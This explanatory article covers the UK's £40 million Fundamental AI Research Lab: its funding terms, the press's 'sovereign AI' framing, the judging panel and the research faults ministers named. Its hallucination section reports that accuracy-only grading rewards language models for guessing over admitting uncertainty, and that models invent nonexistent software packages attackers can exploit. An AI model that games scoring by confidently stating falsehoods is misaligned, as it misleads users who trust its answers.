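# How the UK's £40 million state-backed AI lab was received as a bet on sovereign AI

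## The lab announced in March 2026 and the policy behind it

The Fundamental AI Research Lab is a UK government scheme to fund university research into the basic design of AI systems. The government announced it on 4 March 2026 and offered up to £40 million over six years. Some journalists presented it as a contest with foreign powers, as in Capacity's *UK launches £40m moonshot AI lab to challenge the US and China* (2026). In June 2026 the plan changed to two labs with up to £60 million between them, as described in SES's *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*.

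The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of AI policy, announced the lab in a press release titled *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the money a long-term investment and said the next big AI breakthroughs had to happen in Britain. DSIT wanted blue-sky research, which scientists choose for its promise, despite a high risk of failure and with no product in view. As examples of research topics, it gave familiar faults of current models, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In addition to the funding, it promised time on public supercomputers, which it valued at tens of millions of pounds.

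A competition to set up the lab opened on 4 March, with applications due at the end of the month. DSIT did not name a host university, director or site because nobody had applied yet. Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and one of DSIT's AI ambassadors, led the judging panel. UKRI's call for proposals, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, left most of the design to the applicants. They could propose a physical or virtual centre, and they had to find their own academic director. They also chose the research agenda, provided that it was new, fundamental and different from what commercial AI labs were already pursuing.

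UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the country's largest public research funder, according to the OECD's *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026). DSIT (2025) expected it to invest £38.6 billion in research and development over the four financial years from 2026/27. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's seven research councils, ran the competition and was to pay the grants.

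In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government broke up DSIT and divided its functions among other departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026). Rishi Sunak had set up the department in 2023, according to *All change in government departments for the tech sector* from BCS, the IT profession's chartered institute. UKRI moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The references to DSIT in the lab's original terms predate the breakup.

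### From the Action Plan to the UKRI strategy

The policy that led up to March 2026 refers repeatedly to frontier developers and sovereign AI. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on without permission from foreign firms or states. People who use the term "sovereign AI" disagree about how much it requires, and ministers and their advisers have not used it consistently.

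Most of the policy goes back to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote at the government's request. Among its 50 recommendations was a call for Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", by which Clifford meant that it should have national champions at the frontier of AI. He argued that the existing frontier firms were so far ahead that private investors alone would not fund a new challenger, at least for the next two or three years. The state would therefore have to step in, in the manner of Japan's trade ministry or Singapore's development board in the 1960s.

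Clifford's last recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, with a mandate to maximise the country's stake in frontier AI. It would invest in start-ups, form joint ventures, find sites for data centres, open up public data and help bring founders to Britain. He also recommended expanding the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded supercomputers that researchers and small firms can use, to at least twenty times its capacity by 2030. Here he used "sovereign" more narrowly, to mean computing power that the public sector owns or allocates, which he expected to be the smallest part of the national supply. None of his 50 recommendations was for a university laboratory like the one DSIT announced fourteen months later.

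The government accepted nearly all of the plan the day it was published. In its response, DSIT promised a new function to strengthen sovereign AI capabilities by supporting national champions. The Spending Review of June 2025 allocated £2 billion to the Action Plan, including up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. By January 2026 the unit had made a modest start. In an update on the plan, the UK government (2026) listed grants of computing time to researchers and start-ups, £8 million for a consortium assembling data for drug discovery, and support for a fellowship scheme. In its next phase, due to begin in April 2026 under the venture capitalist James Wise, the unit was to invest the £500 million in British AI companies.

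The House of Commons science committee had meanwhile asked for a definition of sovereign AI capability, an assessment of how much of it the UK had, and a way to measure it. Liz Kendall, then the secretary of state at DSIT, replied in a December letter that described sovereign capability as equipping the country to become "a global leader in AI" (Kendall, 2025). This defines competitiveness more than independence, and a country could meet it while renting most of its models from abroad. The rest of the letter listed programmes and sums but gave no way to measure the capability.

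A narrower question, about the merits of a "Sovereign Frontier Lab", came in January 2026. Narayan answered it in writing in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), less than a month before the Fundamental AI Research Lab was announced. He acknowledged that American companies supplied most frontier models. He wrote that the government's approach was to keep access to the world's best models while safeguarding national interests, and to build British capability in selected areas: computing power on British soil, promising companies and trained people. He neither promised a state-backed rival to the frontier developers nor expressly ruled one out.

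The lab belongs most directly to UKRI's first AI strategy, published in February 2026. UKRI committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years and described this as its largest single investment area for 2026 to 2030. That is about 4% of the £38.6 billion it expected to invest, though other UKRI programmes also fund AI work. The strategy covers three projects, together worth up to £423 million, that ministers had already announced: scientific discovery with AI, cloud computing for the AIRR, and an upgrade to a Cambridge supercomputer.

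The strategy has six priority areas, which range from skills to data and infrastructure. Under the first, technology development, UKRI promised to invest at scale in the mathematics, computer science and engineering that underlie new AI systems. The Fundamental AI Research Lab was an early part of that investment, and DSIT described it that way less than a fortnight after the strategy came out. UKRI's first aim in the call was to secure "the UK's stake in the next generation of AI systems", which is close to the mandate Clifford had written for the Sovereign AI Unit. But Clifford had imagined public investment in companies, whereas the lab was to be funded by a research council grant to a university, with the rules that such grants carry.

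### The terms of the grant

One of those rules concerns full economic cost, the total cost of a research project to the university. A British university calculates this figure when it applies for a grant. The research council normally pays 80% of it and the university must find the rest elsewhere, according to UKRI's *Costs you can apply for*. A sum in a grant announcement can therefore be either the full cost or the council's share, and the call for the lab used both.

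The funding consisted of three grants. The first was an 18-month research grant with a full economic cost of up to £7.5 million, of which EPSRC would pay £6 million. The second was a training grant of up to £1.9 million over six years, paid in full by EPSRC, to support at least ten doctoral students. The third and largest was a five-year research grant, which the winner would receive only after passing a stage gate, a review that decides whether a project gets the rest of its funding. UKRI listed this grant as £40 million at full economic cost in one place and as up to £32 million in another. The figures are consistent because £32 million is 80% of £40 million, the same share EPSRC would pay of the first grant.

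| Grant | Full economic cost (up to) | EPSRC pays (up to) | When the money is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, first 18 months | £7.5 million | £6 million | At the first award |
| Doctoral training, six years | £1.9 million | £1.9 million | At the first award |
| Research, five further years | £40 million | £32 million | After the stage gate |
| Total | £49.4 million | £39.9 million | |

The press release's £40 million is the right-hand total, rounded up. EPSRC's own breakdown, in UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form*, also comes to about £40 million, with about £38 million for research and £2 million for training. At the maximum funding, the host institutions would have to add about £9.5 million of their own.

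The funding was "up to" £40 million, of which a winning university could count on £7.9 million at most. The other £32 million, four-fifths of the total, depended on a future review of a proposal that nobody had yet written.

On the original timetable, the first grants would start on 1 May 2026. About six months later, the lab would submit a full application for the five-year grant, and an expert panel would interview its leaders. EPSRC aimed to give a decision by the start of February 2027. The new grant would begin that May, six months before the first one ended, and the programme would end in spring 2032.

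EPSRC split the award this way mainly for speed. DSIT and EPSRC wanted the lab running by May, and a programme of this size would ordinarily need a much longer application. According to the form UKRI published on the scheme's likely effects on different groups, the first round would test whether applicants had a vision and could lead a large programme, while partnerships, responsible research, and equality and diversity would get closer scrutiny at the stage gate. The gap between the decision and the end of the first grant was also deliberate, so that researchers on fixed-term contracts would have at least six months' notice if the money stopped.

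Doctoral students had more secure funding, because the training grant would run for its full six years whatever the panel decided. The university had to show that it could supervise them in either case, and the lab's research could not rely on their labour. Up to half of the students could come from abroad, as EPSRC had raised the limit from 30%. At UKRI's minimum stipend and fee for 2026/27, ten students would cost about £1.1 million over four years before inflation. The rest of the £1.9 million could go towards higher stipends, research expenses and running the training programme.

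UKRI separately guaranteed the lab computing time in kind, at 2 million GPU hours a year on the AIRR, or 3 million over the first 18 months. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip most used to train AI models, so 2 million a year is about what 228 chips would provide running continuously. The AIRR's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has another 1,024, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The most generous of the AIRR's standard application routes allowed a project 150,000 GPU hours over six months, and the lab would receive nearly seven times that rate for years.

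Despite the guarantee, the government could move the lab's work back in the queue when it needed the machines for something else, such as a national crisis, though it would give notice and help to reschedule. The lab could not easily make up the lost computing time with its own hardware, at least at first, because the initial grant excluded any single piece of equipment worth more than £25,000.

In return for the money, EPSRC expected to be closely involved in the lab. The lab's leaders would meet EPSRC and DSIT officials at least monthly until the stage gate, and afterwards EPSRC would have a place on the leadership board. The leaders also had to set up an independent advisory board, make data and code as open as possible, and seek substantial funding from industry or other partners, so that the lab could move towards supporting itself by the time the grant ended. Companies could not lead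 a bid, and applicants could not add formal partners until the stage gate.

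## How the announcement came to be read as a bid for sovereign AI

Neither DSIT's press release of 4 March 2026 nor UKRI's call for proposals uses the word "sovereign" or presents the lab as a way to rely less on American companies. The only frontier developer named in the press release is Google DeepMind, which DSIT mentioned because one of its executives was to chair the judging panel. Several outlets nevertheless said that Britain wanted the lab in order to depend less on American or other foreign AI.

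The press release makes a different kind of patriotic claim, about being first with new ideas. DSIT wrote of keeping the UK "in the fast lane" and called the country "uniquely placed" to lead this kind of research. Being first would not by itself free the UK from foreign suppliers, since a country can lead a field of science and still buy the resulting products from abroad.

### From the press release to the headlines

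The most prominent report was by Madhumita Murgia in the Financial Times, though its content is clear only in outline, from other outlets' accounts. The summary on Ground News, a site that collects headlines, describes a new "state-backed body" modelled on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder of high-risk research modelled on the American defence research agency DARPA. That summary does not mention sovereignty. The link between the Financial Times and the theme of independence comes from *UK Government Launches £40 Million AI Research Lab to Challenge US Dominance* (Park, 2026), which credits the newspaper with the original story and reports that the government had positioned the lab as essential infrastructure for "tech independence". This is weak evidence of what Murgia wrote, because the article's page is labelled "Needs Review" and credits two different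 writers.

The Pakistani broadcaster BOL News gave the fullest version of the sovereignty story in *UK unveils £40M frontier AI lab to strengthen tech independence*, reporting that the UK planned to build "sovereign AI" and rely less on Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. It did not credit the Financial Times, but it made the same comparison with ARIA and reported remarks by Narayan that are not in the press release. The overlap suggests a common source, perhaps Murgia's article. The talk of independence may therefore have started with her, a minister who spoke to her, or someone who rewrote the story later.

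BTW Media later reported, citing another outlet, The News, that the lab would reduce reliance on foreign technologies. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK Plans £40M State-Backed AI Research Lab to Challenge U.S. and China* went further, stating that "the sovereign AI frame is explicit". It listed the government's press release as its source, but the release does not frame the lab that way.

Some of the trade press linked the lab to sovereign AI independently of the Financial Times. On the day of the announcement, Tech.eu's *UK government commits £40M to discover AI “breakthroughs” in new AI lab* described a government looking "to rev up its sovereign AI credentials" and mentioned the Sovereign AI Unit launched the year before. Capacity took most of its article from the press release but added a passage on whether Britain could catch up with the United States and China, which listed "limited sovereign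 compute capacity" among the country's handicaps. The connection was reasonable, because ministers had been promising sovereign capability for more than a year, and a reporter who had followed them could easily read the same promise into a plan for breakthroughs made in Britain.

Other outlets stayed closer to the text of the announcement. Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* opened with the funding and the invitation to researchers. Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation* quoted DSIT's plan to rethink how AI tools are built, and took Narayan to be talking about global leadership.

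Meanwhile, the government was using the word "sovereign" for something else. In April, Kendall launched Sovereign AI, the state's investment arm for AI companies. Her speech, published as the UK government's *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, was about gaining "greater control" over the technology. The press's label for the lab proved more premature than wrong, since UKRI itself wrote of "UK sovereignty" when it announced the two labs in June.

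### Narayan's two arguments

Narayan said in the press release that he wanted British researchers to make the breakthroughs at home because then "we can make sure our values are baked in from the outset". He did not name the values or explain how a research result would reflect them.

It is easy to imagine how some research could reflect a country's values. For example, a method that makes a model's reasoning easier to inspect would suit a country that expects its public bodies to explain their decisions. But UKRI wanted the lab to share its data and code as openly as possible, so a company in California or Shenzhen could adopt a British design for, say, longer memory and still choose its own training data and rules for how the model behaves. Much of what people mean by a model's values comes from those choices, which the lab would not control.

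Narayan's other argument is available only in paraphrase. According to BOL News, he said that Britain was an ideal place for leading AI researchers because they could work without heavy influence from the government or large corporations. He hoped that their work would lead to new companies and highly skilled people. This argument is about researchers' independence from their funders, whereas sovereign AI is about a country's independence from its suppliers. It sounds like a pitch to researchers who might otherwise take a job at a frontier developer.

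The grant terms support him on the choice of research, which UKRI left largely to the applicants, but less on how the lab was run. UKRI required an "independent" advisory board that met quarterly, but DSIT and industry had to be represented on it. The lab also had to report on its progress every six months and could expect formal reviews after about three and five years. Readers may disagree about whether that amounts to heavy influence, but it is more supervision than the word "freedom" suggests.

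### Why the lab is not another ARIA

The comparison with ARIA fits the type of research, since both schemes favour blue-sky work. It fits the institutions badly.

ARIA is a research funding agency that the government set up with £800 million, a chief executive and its own board, according to Physics World's *UK creates ‘high-risk, high reward’ research funding agency*. Its first chair was Clifford, who later wrote the Action Plan. ARIA's full-time programme directors design research programmes lasting several years and decide how to distribute the funds. Ministers wanted the agency to avoid the paperwork that slows grants from other public funders. The board also protects ARIA's willingness to take risks. In ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*, the chair described redirecting money when things do not work out as part of good stewardship.

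The Fundamental AI Research Lab was to be funded by EPSRC, the sort of funder that ARIA was meant to improve on. EPSRC would award a grant to a university or another eligible research organisation, under its standard conditions and some extra ones. The lab's director would have no fund to distribute at will. Applicants faced eight assessment criteria, and the budget had to include a paid post for equality, diversity and inclusion. These requirements are ordinary for a large public grant in Britain, and they give taxpayers a way to check on the work. But a director who must soon pass a stage-gate review to receive most of the money has a reason to show early, presentable results. ARIA's design is supposed to relieve that pressure.

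EPSRC's role here is comparable to ARIA's, and the lab is more like one of the teams that ARIA funds. The phrase "state-backed body" correctly describes the lab's funding, but it can suggest that the lab is a new public agency with its own powers.

### "Frontier lab" and fundamental research

BOL News put "frontier AI lab" in its headline, although it correctly reported in the article that the lab would mainly do fundamental research. BTW Media said the lab would focus on frontier systems, which it defined as highly advanced models that can perform complex tasks in many domains.

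In AI, "frontier lab" usually means one of the companies developing the most advanced models, although all good research takes place at the frontier of knowledge. UKRI had told applicants not to duplicate the main work of those companies, and said the advances it wanted would not come simply from making models larger. A proposal to train a British rival to ChatGPT would therefore have gone against its instructions.

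The misdescription changes what readers expect the lab to produce. A frontier developer succeeds by releasing a model that people use, but this lab could succeed by publishing a better way for models to learn, even if an American company built the first product on it. Park warned finance directors that a credible frontier capability in the UK might one day lead to rules requiring regulated industries to buy British models. But the call did not require the lab to produce a model that a bank or hospital could buy.

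### Four things "sovereign" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from the word "sovereign", which has several meanings when applied to AI. Four months before the announcement, ai@cam and the Bennett School of Public Policy, both at the University of Cambridge, published *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief that tried to sort out these meanings. It defined AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to "develop, control, and govern AI technologies according to its own priorities". It divided AI into layers, including research, data, hardware, models and applications, and argued that a medium-sized country should decide which layers matter most to it, since self-sufficiency in all of them was unrealistic and, for many uses, undesirable.

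The brief predates the lab and does not discuss it, but its layers help distinguish four claims that the coverage treated as one: that a country owns its models, that it controls its computing power, that it has the expertise, and that it can choose its suppliers.

Owning models protects a country from a foreign company that withdraws or alters a system its hospitals or ministries depend on. ai@cam pointed out that a supplier can do this remotely and immediately, unlike a manufacturer that stops shipping vaccines. The lab could help only indirectly, perhaps by inventing a design that another British organisation then used to train a large model. It had no instructions to train or maintain one for public use.

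Control of computing power is a separate problem. The lab would use the state's supercomputers but not add to them. Ministers have some control because they can decide whose work runs first on these machines. They do not control the supply of new chips, because Britain has no plants that could make them.

The lab could contribute most to the country's expertise. UKRI wanted it to attract leading researchers from abroad, and to have the equivalent of at least six full-time postdoctoral researchers to support its doctoral students. A government that can call on such people can judge what foreign suppliers offer and could start its own project in an emergency. But the UK was already strong in expertise. In July 2025 ai@cam gathered people from universities, industry, civil society and government to assess the UK's position. They rated research and talent as both strong and critical to sovereignty,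 and computing power and large general-purpose models as critical but weak. These ratings are the attendees' opinions rather than measurements, but few people familiar with British AI would reverse them. The lab would therefore add to an existing strength without narrowing the main gaps, in computing power and large models.

Expertise can also move to foreign companies. ai@cam argued that Britain produces excellent research that mostly benefits overseas businesses, because British firms struggle to find customers at home. A doctoral student trained at public expense may well later work for Google or OpenAI, and nothing in UKRI's terms prevented this.

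The power to choose suppliers is the most modest kind of sovereignty, and the closest to what the Cambridge researchers wanted. A country has it if it can turn down a bad offer, switch to another provider or do without for a while. The researchers thought the main tools were public procurement, which could give British firms a first large customer, and competition policy, which could stop dominant companies from locking customers in. The lab had no part in either. Its open code might help new suppliers enter the market, and the researchers also saw open-source development as a way to reduce dependence. But that would take years, and someone would still have to turn the code into a service that public bodies wanted to buy.

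### A Google DeepMind executive in the chair

The choice of Raia Hadsell to chair the judging panel looks odd if the lab was a bid for independence from Google. She has worked for Google DeepMind since 2014 and leads its frontier AI work. The company is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent. A parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* lists her as one of three government AI ambassadors, each appointed for only two days a year.

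UKRI also hoped the lab would "attract inward investment from frontier labs", the companies it was supposedly meant to escape, along with multinational investment and private capital. This was one of five aims for the lab, and EPSRC (2026) repeated it in its equality assessment of the scheme. Companies could contribute by endowing professorships, topping up academic salaries or hosting researchers in their own buildings.

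Hardly any named commentators took up the matter in March, so the arguments on each side have to come from the documents. Capacity reported Hadsell's role and quoted her enthusiasm for the proposals to come. Tech.eu called her a researcher at Google DeepMind without further comment. Tech Jacks Solutions named her employer and, two paragraphs later, described the lab as a way to depend less on American technology companies, but did not remark on the combination.

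The arrangement can reasonably be called contradictory. The panel would see the best unpublished ideas of many of Britain's strongest AI groups, and its chair worked for a company that competes with those groups for staff and could profit from their results. She would also help to decide which research was different enough from commercial work, a question in which her employer had an interest. The call has no rule on how the chair should handle her own conflicts of interest. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, the government's general agreement with her employer, provides that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitive processes. But that clause protects the fairness of contests the company might enter, whereas here its executive was a judge.

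On the other hand, UKRI was looking for research that frontier developers were not doing, and someone who runs research at one of those companies is well placed to recognise it. An academic panel might have funded an idea that a company had already tried and abandoned. Hadsell also could not award the grant alone. The panel made a recommendation, and EPSRC made the final decision, in which it could consider the wider strategic context as well as quality. UKRI also invited applicants to report conflicts of interest in confidence so that it could consider them when choosing panel members.

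The second case is stronger if one judges the lab by its published aims. UKRI wanted a stake in the next generation of AI, and a country can hold a stake in a field alongside foreign companies. The contradiction comes mainly from the goal of independence, which the coverage added. Even under the published aims, the lack of a stated rule for the chair was a weakness, which EPSRC could have fixed by adding a paragraph.

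Corporate money is the harder issue because its influence could outlast that of a selection panel. If frontier developers provided most of the lab's funding by the end of the grant, they would have a say in a lab meant to explore what they had neglected. The effect would depend on the terms. ai@cam criticised the government's existing partnerships with American AI companies for giving Britain access to technology without building its own capacity, and recommended agreements that require companies to share knowledge and develop technology jointly. UKRI's call took a somewhat similar approach, with staff exchanges in both directions, but left the details to later negotiation.

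Early sponsors of BOLD, the Oxford-led lab that UKRI chose in June, include Iconic, which works on AI for entertainment, and Lendable, a consumer lender. Both are paying for postgraduate posts, according to the University of Oxford's *British Open Ended Learning and Discovery Lab festival launches*. Neither is a frontier developer, so their money serves UKRI's aim of attracting private capital without giving the largest AI companies influence over the lab.

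## The research aims the government named

The UK government's case for the lab was more about faults in current AI models than about independence from foreign suppliers. In its March press release, the government named three faults: hallucinations, short or unreliable memory, and unpredictable reasoning. It wanted researchers to "rethink how AI tools are built" instead of making existing systems larger and training them on more data. It wrote only that fundamental research "could tackle" these faults. Global Government Forum made this sound firmer when it reported that the lab "would be tasked" with developing more accurate and trustworthy AI.

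The call for proposals did not require applicants to fix the three faults, which illustrate what ministers hoped for. UKRI left the research agenda to applicants because the field was broad and it wanted approaches that would meet future needs as well as current ones. It referred to the "structural limitations of current systems" without listing them, and saw an opportunity for Britain in the theory of AI and in overcoming obstacles in its methods. It also required the work to differ from that of commercial labs, assuming that companies avoid research that is too early or too risky. An applicant could have won with a proposal that never mentioned hallucinations, and the lab has no duty to fix any of the three faults.

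### Hallucinations

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run it on an enormous amount of text and adjust it to give a high probability to the word that comes next. This process does not mark sentences as true or false. The model learns spelling and grammar well because the same patterns recur millions of times. It cannot learn an obscure person's birthday if the date is missing from the text, but it does learn what a birthday looks like, so it produces a plausible date when asked.

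*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proved that some of these errors would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. The proof, by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, uses the fact that anyone can sort true statements from false ones with a language model by checking whether it gives each statement a high probability. Roughly, the model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting. Birthdays are hard to sort because no pattern separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

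They also estimated that the share of arbitrary facts a model gets wrong should be at least the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the text mentions them repeatedly. The estimate assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, which pretraining encourages.

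Developers then train the model further to correct its errors, but the way they grade it can undermine this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both can answer 60 questions correctly without guessing and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score if a wrong answer costs a point |
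|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Admits when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

A developer who goes by the usual score will choose the model that makes 30 false statements. Penalizing wrong answers reverses the ranking. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With no penalty, that threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. It rises to 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

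OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher on accuracy, with 24% of answers right against 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 26% wrong because it declined to answer about half of them.

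The best models showed the same trade-off in autumn 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its published scores imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer right, about 59%, but only about 5% wrong, which gave it the best overall score. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate. It gave a wrong answer to just 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

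In early March, around the time of the lab's announcement, Artificial Analysis put the highest accuracy at 56%. Accuracy has risen quickly since then, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy. A low hallucination rate is harder to interpret, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, however little it knows. Around September, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

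There has been less progress in stopping models from inventing software packages. A model that writes code sometimes tells the user to install a package that does not exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under that name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five recent models each invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024. None of the five was a leading model by the end of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

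OpenAI's explanation raises a problem for the government's argument, because OpenAI's main remedy does not involve rethinking how AI is built. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can decide when to guess. They tested this on four leading models, along with a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer would have had reason to drop it. When the question stated the scoring, a version of the check improved the scores of all four models.

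But better marking did not fix overconfidence. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was three or nine points, so they would have done better by never answering. They had been told the penalty but still guessed too often.

### Memory

The government referred to "short memory" in one place and "unreliable memory" in another. These are different problems, and developers have made far more progress on lengthening memory than on making it reliable.

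A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it does not learn from a conversation as a person would. It generates its replies from the current text, which includes the user's instructions, any documents and whatever it has written so far. The context window is the most text the model can handle at once. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.

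Long windows require a lot of computation because of attention, the mechanism by which most language models relate words to one another. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every token before it. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 2,000 tokens requires about 2 million. Doubling the length quadruples the work because there are twice as many tokens, and each is compared with twice as many earlier tokens on average.

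Other parts of the model's work grow more slowly, so the total cost does not quadruple. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running three models that anyone can download. Each new token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

Developers have lengthened context windows anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of 1.05 million tokens, or about 790,000 words, more than enough for *War and Peace*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. By the end of 2026, the complaint that models have short memories was already out of date, at least within a single conversation.

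A model can accept a whole novel and still lose track of the plot. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The models were very good at finding a stated fact, but much worse at following a long series of changes, such as the position of balls under repeatedly swapped cups, or at learning a pattern from many examples, such as a chess player's style. On these harder tasks, performance fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, leading commercial models often did no better at the cup game than a naive strategy such as random guessing. The researchers had told the models not to use code, which would make the game easy, so a product that lets a model run code might do better.

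The position of information also matters, even in fairly short texts. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, made the least use of evidence in the middle of texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. *ATLAS* (2026) covers 26 models and texts of up to a million tokens. Most models' performance declined steadily as texts grew to 128,000 tokens, and some dropped sharply beyond that.

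It is unclear whether training models to reason at length helps. In *ATLAS*, models with this training held up better than models without it. But Yen and colleagues compared several models with their earlier versions and found that the training often made them worse. Many used their whole word allowance on reasoning and never gave an answer. Training on longer texts helps up to a point and then lowers performance, according to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026).

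For now, engineers can often work around the problem. Belcak and colleagues had two leading models summarise their progress at intervals and start again from the summary. Across six tests of long tasks, such as fixing software, accuracy stayed within about six percentage points of the usual method and sometimes improved. The researchers estimate that costs fell by more than half. Summaries do lose details, so a model that later needs the result of one coin toss may not find it unless the software also keeps a full, searchable record. The method doesn't give the model a better memory, but it may be enough for many office tasks.

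### Reasoning

Some of the unpredictability is deliberate. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. It is more troubling when a model solves one version of a problem and fails another that is almost identical.

Suppose a model has trained on thousands of word problems about buying apples. It can get the next one right by working out what the question asks, or by recognising the wording and repeating the steps that usually follow. Both methods score equally well in training, so nothing forces the model to learn the more general one. If the exact problem was in its training text, it may just reproduce the answer. But when someone changes the names, rewrites "$5" as "5 dollars" or adds an irrelevant detail, the pattern it learned may no longer fit.

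Earlier experiments support this explanation. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) concludes from them that models often recite procedures, and that memorised problems account for part of the drop on new versions. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), three widely used models changed their answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of problems after trivial changes to names or number formats.

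Those were models that anyone can download, and some commercial models are much steadier. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), changing the names and numbers in a test of 1,000 school maths problems lowered the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by only 1.3 percentage points. Having it write code to solve the problems did not make it steadier. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes many leading systems as collapsing after minor rephrasing, but it bases this on a test from 2024.

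Harsher changes to test problems still lower models' scores. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition maths problems in 13 ways, including distorted sentence structure and visual encodings. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. All the models did fairly well when words were substituted, so the test partly measured how well they read strangely formatted text. Even so, few people would have guessed from Claude's usual results that it would do so much worse than its rivals. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a buyer would have to test each one to know whether it had the same weakness.

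### What commercial labs leave undone

Frontier developers work on all three problems. OpenAI helped produce the leading theory of hallucination. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor when answering questions with a search engine, and 35% fewer when relying on its own knowledge. No model in the company's tests scored above 70% overall. Customers want dependable AI, so the companies have commercial reasons to continue this work.

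UKRI's condition can still make sense if it applies to methods. A university could work on hallucinations in a way no company had tried, although applicants could not be sure what companies had tried in private. The documents and the recent research suggest four opportunities: new architectures, new learning rules, theory and openness.

An architecture is the basic design of a model, including how it stores and combines information. Researchers have repeatedly proposed designs in which each new word takes the same amount of computation however long the text, but Belcak and colleagues note that the industry has never fully adopted them. Companies have adopted them in part. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder Next, three of every four layers use a substitute for standard attention that needs less computation. A public lab would have to go beyond such mixed designs to meet UKRI's test of novelty.

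To play the cup game well, a model only needs to remember the current position of each ball, which takes a small, fixed amount of memory however many swaps there are. Yen and colleagues found that many models instead wrote out every swap until they ran out of room, and took this as a sign of a fundamental limitation in how current models use their internal memory. A university team could look for a design without that limitation, but finding out whether it still works in a model of commercial size would depend partly on funding.

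A learning rule is the procedure that changes a model's internal settings in response to data. A rule that let a model keep learning safely after its release could give it a memory that outlasts any context window. Such a rule might help less with hallucinations. Pretraining uses fluent text in which false statements aren't marked as false, and OpenAI argues that marking them would still leave some errors, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays can't be predicted from patterns. A better rule might at least help a model recognise gaps in its knowledge.

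UKRI mentioned theory more directly than the other openings, and many theoretical questions remain unanswered. For example, models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though titles usually appear in many places and the estimate based on facts that appear once would therefore imply few errors. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such information. If they are right, the government's call for a new design has more merit than their proposal for new marking schemes would suggest.

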